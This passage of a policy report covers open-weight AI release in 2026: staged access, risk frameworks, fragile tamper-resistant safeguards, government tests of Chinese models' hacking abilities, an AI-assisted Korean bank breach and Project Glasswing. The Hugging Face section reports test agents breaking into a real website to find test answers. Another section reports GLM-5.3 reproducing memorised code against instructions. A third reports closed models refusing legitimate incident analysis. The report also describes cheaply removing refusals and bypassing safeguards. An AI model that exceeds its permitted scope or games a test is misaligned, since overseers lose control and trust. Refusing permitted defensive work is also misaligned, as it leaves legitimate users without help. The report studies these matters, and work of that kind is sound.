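Mira Murati, who was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, now runs Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 the company published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, and then an essay on how to release more dangerous models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that the safety of a release depends on the model and on how well prepared everyone else is. It gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Defenders who have used such a model for some months will be better prepared when attackers get one.

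The company proposes several kinds of access that a developer could open before publishing the weights:

- Trusted defenders use the model early, to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers, for instance to build tools that detect attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings and test what it can do without safeguards.
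- The public uses a monitored version, so that the developer can see what kinds of misuse people attempt.

At each point the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it might never release the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favours tiers of access and criticises people who treat openness as a goal in itself.

The main attraction of a staged release is that the developer can still withdraw access until it publishes the weights. However, monitoring the early stages shows only what people do when they know the developer may be watching, and a serious attacker who expects the weights to be published has good reason to wait. The early stages are therefore better for giving defenders time than for predicting how criminals will use the published model.

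Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without these criteria, a developer under commercial pressure could call almost any schedule a staged release. Thinking Machines also has an interest in the proposal, because it sells a service for fine-tuning models on its own servers. The proposal could still be right. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

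Thinking Machines relied mainly on marginal risk for Inkling. Four outside organisations tested the model before release, covering general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and attempts by the model to escape control. The company also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than other open models did. This fine-tuning test was milder than OpenAI's, which also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play. It advises businesses to put filters around the model, but these will not stop attackers who run it without them.

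### Where to draw the line

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in 2026. The framework takes its "red lines" and "yellow lines" from an earlier framework for AI in general. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks, and yellow lines are early warnings that a developer needs stronger precautions.

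The lines define three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving approved researchers access or by hosting the model while it considers publication. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after publication, the developer cannot recall the weights, so others have to improve their defences.

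Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that an open model should reach a risk threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot screen users or block misuse. The developer should weigh this against society's ability to withstand an attack, which open models may improve by helping defenders. A model that is too dangerous to publish now could therefore become acceptable in a few years.

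OpenAI did not lower its High threshold for gpt-oss, but it did measure the model after hostile fine-tuning. This accounts for much of the difference between open and closed models, though not for the larger number of people who might try to misuse an open one. The framework gives no figure or formula for how much lower the threshold should be, so developers have to use their judgement. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and the developer that chooses the zone is also the one that wants to publish. But under the framework a developer must consider not publishing. A developer that only compares its model with existing ones may never have to consider this if each release is only slightly better than the last.

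### Safeguards that nobody has proved

Many of these problems would matter less if developers could make safeguards permanent. Researchers have tried many ways of training models to resist tampering, and those who report success often claim resistance to thousands of hostile fine-tuning examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other researchers attack the same models, the best defences last only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

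The paper treats data filtering as more promising but leaves open whether it will work across many languages, for images and video, and for much larger models. It also leaves open whether resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning is enough, since an attacker may be able to run them in minutes for tens of dollars. Obtaining good training material may be harder for the attacker, but nobody has established how hard it is.

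Some technical compromises between open and closed release are even less certain. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers and let users run the rest, but attackers may reconstruct the missing part, and sending data back and forth slows the model. It could lock a model to particular secure chips, which few users have. Or it could publish the model in encrypted form, though current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of what gpt-oss has.

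Watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model or its output, could help investigators trace misuse but would not prevent it. Fine-tuning, compressing or merging models can make current watermarks undetectable.

### What a smaller developer could not do alone

Filtering takes little computing power. The filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used in training. By comparison, OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. O'Brien and colleagues have published their code, so a company like Arcee could adapt it.

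Knowing what to remove is the expensive part of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from more than 24,000 documents that other researchers had collected and that people must apply to use. Creating that collection and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000. A small developer could borrow this work for biology, but for a subject without such a collection it would need specialists who know which facts are dangerous. A developer may also discover only at the end of training that its filter failed. A large laboratory can perhaps afford to train the model again, but a company whose entire range of models for a year cost $20 million, as Arcee's did, probably cannot.

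Worst-case testing is harder to afford. Most companies that can train a model can also remove its refusals and rerun public tests, but they cannot match the attacker in OpenAI's study. The computing for a single exercise would cost $1 million or more, at least a twentieth of what Arcee spent on its 2025 models, and skilled staff would cost extra. OpenAI also had its own advanced training software, which an outsider cannot simply buy.

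For one of its tests, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures that nobody could find online, then had 12 other experts attempt the questions to provide a human score. Meta also used private tests on dangerous pathogens. Public tests are a poor substitute. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used public test with four options per question. A small developer could learn very little about its model's danger from such a test. To do better, it needs a partner that holds the private tests and will let an outsider use them.

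Staged release requires less scientific knowledge but more organisation. The developer has to host the model, watch for misuse and decide which applicants are defenders. Thinking Machines already had a hosting business when it proposed this. A non-profit that publishes weights because it cannot afford to serve millions of users would have to find another company to host the model, and a start-up might lose customers to a rival while the release was delayed.

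A developer can easily write down red and yellow lines, but it needs the tests to tell which side of a line its model is on. Concordia AI and Z.ai ask for only simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier, which would include research models like Ai2's. A small company that came close to the frontier would face standardised tests, and one that went beyond the frontier would also need an outside audit. It could buy or borrow the computing power for these, but it would need others to judge its model independently and to give it access to secret tests. Whether the government should provide this help became part of the argument over the White House's testing programme in 2026.

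## Government and private tests of Chinese open models in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Chinese companies released three models, each better at hacking than any open-weight model before it: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August. The British and American government testing offices, the research group Epoch AI, the security firm Irregular and Anthropic examined them. NTIA's 2024 plan had depended on the capability lag being long enough for officials to act. These tests produced the first detailed public estimates of that lag, at least for hacking.

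### How testers turn a score into months

Testers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by giving it a set of tasks, finding the closed model that earned about the same score, and subtracting one release date from the other. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, applies this method to GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. UK AISI gave the model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight required an expert with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best models four months earlier, so UK AISI put the lag at four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before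 it.

UK AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, starting after the attacker has got in, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. That makes the lag just under seven months.

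In 2025 UK AISI privately tested open models released between January and September and found them six to ten months behind. It later concluded that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months. The results on short tasks support this well, but the network result of nearly seven months also falls within the earlier range.

UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than measured.

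CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a different method and also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI combines the results of several tests into one scale with item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. CAISI can therefore compare models that did not all take the same tests. A gain of 400 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about ten in eleven.

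An open model can lag by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. When CAISI ran ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the models it could match, but UK AISI warned that this figure could not predict how long open models would take to match the ones that had just pulled ahead.

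### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two government offices, UK AISI and CAISI, posted their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Officials therefore had some evidence before the weights were due, but only by a few days, and neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to delay the release.

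ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs website code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model earns marks for passing milestones on the way to a complete attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, but Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any. Its marks were all for partial progress, which might save a skilled attacker time but would be of little use to an unskilled one.

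In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly available closed models had already done this, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if it was instructed to and given access. A year earlier, gpt-oss had needed hints to make any progress in OpenAI's simulated networks.

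One success in ten attempts is too little data to establish a success rate, since the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries ten separate networks has about a 65% chance of getting into at least one. The nine failures had no consequences in the simulation, but in a real company each might alert the security staff.

The offices called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most each could do. This is the right way to compare abilities, but it overstates how much more a criminal could do with a closed model, since the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting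 any of the attacks.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks because it considered the model so capable, and used the time to test it and give selected security partners access.

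This was a very short staged release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview since April. Its study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this head start allowed trusted defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Two weeks might be enough to find some flaws, but companies often need longer to fix them and send customers the updates.

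CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* compares Z.ai's own published scores for GLM-5.3 with those of Mythos 5, the restricted model that followed Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on CyberGym) but clearly worse at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

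CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times.

Anthropic's study followed on 29 September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in four, all of which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed. These numbers are small, but open models could apparently do something they could not do two months before.

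Anthropic also had its researchers work with GLM-5.3. In one session the model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash built a browser attack from known flaws. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40. Because the researchers worked for a leading AI company, these sessions are good evidence that the model saves experts time, but much weaker evidence of what a novice could do with it.

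Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous. However, other evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview. CAISI judged the Chinese model to be about four months behind, which matches the gap between Mythos Preview's appearance in April and GLM-5.3's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 built attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 per release, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

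Irregular's results were less alarming. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes 13 simulated attacks, modelled partly on real incidents, in which a model must choose a route, carry out a series of dependent steps and recover from its mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, although counting a single success is a generous standard. In separate assessments with slightly different scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports another result for a leading closed model of 12 out of 12.

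Irregular also found a problem that could affect many such tests. It planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, so it could find a flaw partly by noticing what had changed. This was within the test's rules, and Irregular has seen closed models do it too. But a high score for finding flaws in well-known software may exaggerate how well a model would do on a company's private code, which it has never seen. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular expressly told it not to.

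### Four months or seven

In October Epoch AI came to a different figure from CAISI's. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The main estimates are as follows:

| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
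| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking, from The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Leading American models of about April 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, from Barry | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

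CAISI and Epoch AI each combine several tests into an index, but they use different sets of tests. The choice of tests alone can substantially change the estimated lag between Chinese and US models. If CyberGym were the only test, GLM-5.3 would be level with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and the lag would be about two months. An index that gives more weight to long attacks on networks would probably show a longer lag, since UK AISI found GLM-5.2 weaker at those attacks.

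The April jump makes the estimates even more sensitive. In an invented example, the best closed model scores 60 in February and the next one scores 80 in April. An open model that scores 79 in August is six months behind if testers count back to the last closed model it equalled, but only about four months behind if they draw a smooth line through the closed models' scores. As of August, CAISI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of April, and Epoch AI's puts it level with those of January or February, so the two organisations may differ mainly over whether GLM-5.3 has made up for the April jump. Anthropic's ExploitBench result suggests that it has, at least in attacking browsers.

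CAISI and Epoch AI also disagree about whether open models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking and about six months behind in general ability. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January, a smaller gap than it later reported for hacking.

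An official could reasonably plan for a lag of four months, though it may be longer. All of these estimates start from the date a company announced or released its closed model. The company will have had the model for some time before then, so officials will have more time than the lag if the company tells the government early.

### What the safeguards stopped

A model's abilities matter less if it reliably refuses to use them for crime. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which require an attack but state no criminal purpose. GLM-5.3 likewise refused none of Irregular's tasks.

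Security professionals build attacks to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a model that always refused would be useless to them, so these results are not simply a failure by Z.ai. A closed service can try to limit such work to legitimate users by checking who its customers are. According to CNA, Z.ai planned to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions for verified users and to have other systems screen requests and monitor the model's work. People who run a downloaded copy do not have to use these safeguards.

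Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's commercial interest matters more here than in the ExploitBench comparison, because it was comparing its own safeguards with a rival's. Still, the GLM-5.3 result is consistent with what CAISI and Irregular saw.

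Anyone with the weights can also permanently remove a model's refusals, which would cost a few thousand dollars for GLM-5.3. Anthropic's researchers made an altered version of that model, and Kumari reports that weakening the refusals left most of its normal abilities intact. CAISI did not test altered versions of GLM-5.2 and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

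### The South Korean bank breaches

All of these tests took place in laboratories, but in late September and early October 2026 someone used AI, including a DeepSeek model, to help break into a series of South Korean financial companies. By 5 October seven firms had reported leaks, affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The stolen data included names, incomes, loan limits and resident registration numbers. Regulators saw no sign that the attacker had taken anything that would directly allow unauthorised payments, but warned that criminals might use the data for telephone scams.

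Most of the victims were customers of two firms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports about 40,000 victims at Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 at Shinhan Bank. Two of the largest banks, KB Kookmin and Hana, reported 119 and 89.

Most of what is known about the attacker's use of AI comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which found records of the attacker's AI sessions on publicly accessible servers. The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that searches networks for weaknesses and works out ways to attack them. ARTEX has to connect to a separate language model. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to run GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI.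 The records include requests to Claude for help finding places to sell Korean data.

This evidence is much better than usual for criminals' use of AI, but it has gaps. As of 6 October, the authorities had not definitively established that AI carried out the attacks, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. A Korean firm, Logpresso, later found a possible connection to a Chinese group that attacks websites for hire. But The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group* reports that Logpresso did not consider this proof of who was responsible and could not rule out that several people had taken part.

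AI probably made the attacks faster. According to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, estimated that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. But the methods were mostly familiar. The attacker avoided the banks' core networks and tried less protected systems, such as one that loan brokers used to check applications. The attacker also seems to have tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches. These methods did not obviously require the advanced browser attacks on which GLM-5.3 did well.

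The case for blaming open weights is weaker still. CrowdStrike's researchers thought the attacker had probably reached V4.1-Flash through a reseller or similar intermediary rather than by running a copy. If the intermediary was passing requests on to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could in principle have blocked them, as a closed model's developer could. If the intermediary was running its own copy, the open weights mattered, because DeepSeek had no control over that copy. ARTEX can also connect to closed models, including ChatGPT and Claude, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. Without DeepSeek, an attacker might therefore have had much the same success with one of those, unless the provider noticed and closed the account.

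There is some reason to think closed models would have been harder to use. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes a spying operation, discovered in June 2026, in which Claude Code ran commands while DeepSeek's V4-Pro chose the methods of attack and wrote the scripts. The attackers could have used Claude for both jobs, and may have given the planning to DeepSeek because it refused less often. Price could also explain the choice, since UK AISI found V4-Pro far cheaper to run than the closed models it matched.

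Known cases may also give a false picture of how criminals use open models. Investigators found out about the Korean attacker's models because the attacker had secured their own servers carelessly. Someone who runs an altered model privately and keeps the records private would leave far less to find. The lack of a clear case of harm from a downloaded model is therefore only weak evidence that there has been none.

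### What the new models added

The South Korean case fails most of NTIA's test for marginal risk. Nobody has shown that the attacks depended on published weights, or that an older or closed model would have done much worse. The evidence of marginal risk from GLM-5.3 is much stronger, though it comes from tests rather than known crimes. Unlike gpt-oss a year earlier, GLM-5.3 went well beyond the open models of its day. It built complete browser attacks from a set of flaws on which Kimi K3, previously the strongest open model, had built none. A criminal could not easily get the same help from a closed model either, because Anthropic let only vetted organisations use Mythos Preview.

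Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the risk from automated searches for software flaws assumes that defenders would keep the better tools and that progress would not dramatically favour attackers. These results also test both assumptions. In the summer of 2026, defenders at the companies Anthropic approved did have better tools than criminals, but a small savings bank may well not have had them. Epoch AI's Firefox test also casts doubt on the second assumption, since a public security fix became the starting point for an attack before users could install it. Open models help defenders as well, as Fasano and colleagues accept, so the added danger is not the same as the net effect.

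The summer's releases also show how risk can build up in small steps. On ExploitBench, the best open-weight score rose from between 21% and 24% in June to 32% in July and then, by Z.ai's own figures, to 54% in August. An assessor who compared Kimi K3 only with GLM-5.2 would have seen a modest improvement and no complete attacks, but a comparison of August with June would have shown open models going from well behind Mythos Preview to roughly level with it.

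GLM-5.3 has also raised the baseline for judging American releases, as R1 did in 2025. This strengthens the case for publishing an American model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, but not the case for publishing one that is substantially better at it or dangerous in another field, such as biology.

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle. It says governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should focus more on securing their systems than on restricting models. This is hard to dispute for models already released, since nobody can recall GLM-5.3. But keeping the most capable models closed for four to seven months still has some value if organisations use the time to repair their systems.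 The Korean attacker got into outlying systems at banks that had spent heavily on security. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent about $92 million on it the previous year, according to The Korea Times.

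## The Hugging Face break-in and the argument that open models help defenders

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, and they broke in to look for the answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that Hugging Face's services use. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own.

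The agents ran on closed models whose refusals had been reduced for the test. Hugging Face used an open-weight model from China to investigate the break-in, and supporters of open models have cited the company's experience ever since.

### How Hugging Face investigated

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code.

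Hugging Face did not name these models at first. Its second report, quoted in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The report said they "refused a large part of that work" because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one.

The staff switched to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the traces that would reveal the same intruder elsewhere, work out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

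Some reports went further and credited the Chinese model with fighting off the attack. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had contained the attack very quickly using GLM-5.2, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. But ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the model mostly helped afterwards, in establishing what had happened. It cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the later technical reports and found no evidence that open models had provided significant real-time defence. This fits Hugging Face's first account, which credits GLM-5.2 only with analysing the log. Analysis and defence overlap a little, because staff need to know which credentials an intruder has touched before they can cancel the right ones.

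Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to present the break-in as evidence that they help defenders. Still, it was fairly restrained, and wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### Why defenders want their own copy

The argument for open models begins with refusals, since a provider often can't tell investigators from attackers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that responders must be able to examine malicious code during an incident without their tools refusing or their account being flagged. GLM-5.2 did not refuse even CAISI's attack-building tasks, and if it had refused Hugging Face, the staff could have altered it. Forkast, a news site, reports that a free tool called Heretic can remove the protections from major open-weight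 models in minutes. Attackers can use it too.

Privacy is a separate reason, and it would apply even if closed models never refused anything. The log contained references to working credentials, and a company that has just lost control of some of its secrets has good reason not to send them to another firm. With GLM-5.2, none of this data left Hugging Face's systems. Smaller organisations may find that hard to copy. When a reader asked under the company's post whether a team with few chips could do the same, another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough. The team would still have to buy the machines and set them up before an attack.

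Defenders also want a model that nobody can switch off, such as a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Hugging Face was able to try Fable in July, so the interruption was short for at least some customers. But a security team that relied on either model could have lost it without warning.

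Providers could solve the refusal problem without publishing weights if they verified defenders in advance. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for approved security professionals. Its published examples are finding flaws and testing systems by attacking them, not investigating breaches. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. She advised security teams to keep a self-hosted model as a backup, not as a substitute for providers' safeguards.

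According to Republic World's *AI vs AI*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf objected that defenders need these tools within hours or even minutes and cannot wait for a vetted application programme. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the break-in. Organisations could avoid the delay by applying in advance, but they would still have to send their logs to the provider and could still lose access.

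### Research that needs the weights

Some defensive research requires a model's weights and cannot be done through an API. Researchers needed the weights of protected models to show, by attacking them, how quickly tamper-resistant safeguards fail. That finding also matters to developers of closed models, who need to know what a thief could do with stolen weights. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, calls open weights and data the core currency of recent AI research.

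Brookings also argues that open models are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them. But outsiders can still test a closed model's behaviour, as UK AISI and CAISI did, and much of the research that needs weights can use less capable models, such as the small ones in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Researchers' needs are therefore a strong reason to keep publishing models in general, but a weaker reason to publish one that is exceptionally good at hacking.

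### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a different approach with Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic later extended access to 150 more organisations.

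Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose partners whose code runs on other people's machines, because a repair by Microsoft or Apple protects customers who never use the model. The partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

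Outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000 flaws, because software companies usually keep a flaw secret until users have had time to update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

There is more public information about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to Anthropic dashboard figures posted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By 2 November Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 fixes. The share fixed had doubled to 12%, but the number of flaws with no known fix had nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

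*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and compared them with the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found. This comparison is unfair, since maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws. The difference between 217 fixes and 629 is harder to explain, though part of it may arise because Anthropic withholds details of each flaw until a disclosure period ends.

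Garrity also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This may be because most of the flaws were never very useful to attackers or because defenders fixed them in time, but the count alone doesn't show which.

### Who is left out

Glasswing has created a lot of work for open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. By early November, the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low in severity. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) estimates that evaluating a single report may take hours or days, and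 some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. Maintainers then have to sort the findings themselves. Money may help them more than the scanner does. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others funded $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers assess and repair flaws. An open model as good as Mythos Preview would let maintainers scan without asking Anthropic, but it would not give them more time to check the findings.

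Small security teams, however, also have to protect software that outsiders are unlikely to check. A savings bank gets Microsoft's Windows fixes like everyone else, but Glasswing partners are unlikely to examine the system the bank built for loan brokers. The attacker in South Korea targeted that kind of system.

Such a bank can still use weaker models on general sale. Anthropic acknowledges that many of these already find large numbers of flaws, and reports that its business customers patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. Those customers were mostly repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer. Being left out of Glasswing may matter more to small teams as attacks get cheaper. Analysts at Moody's, the credit-rating company, warn that AI could make smaller firms more worthwhile targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically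 Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

### Whether equal access helps defenders

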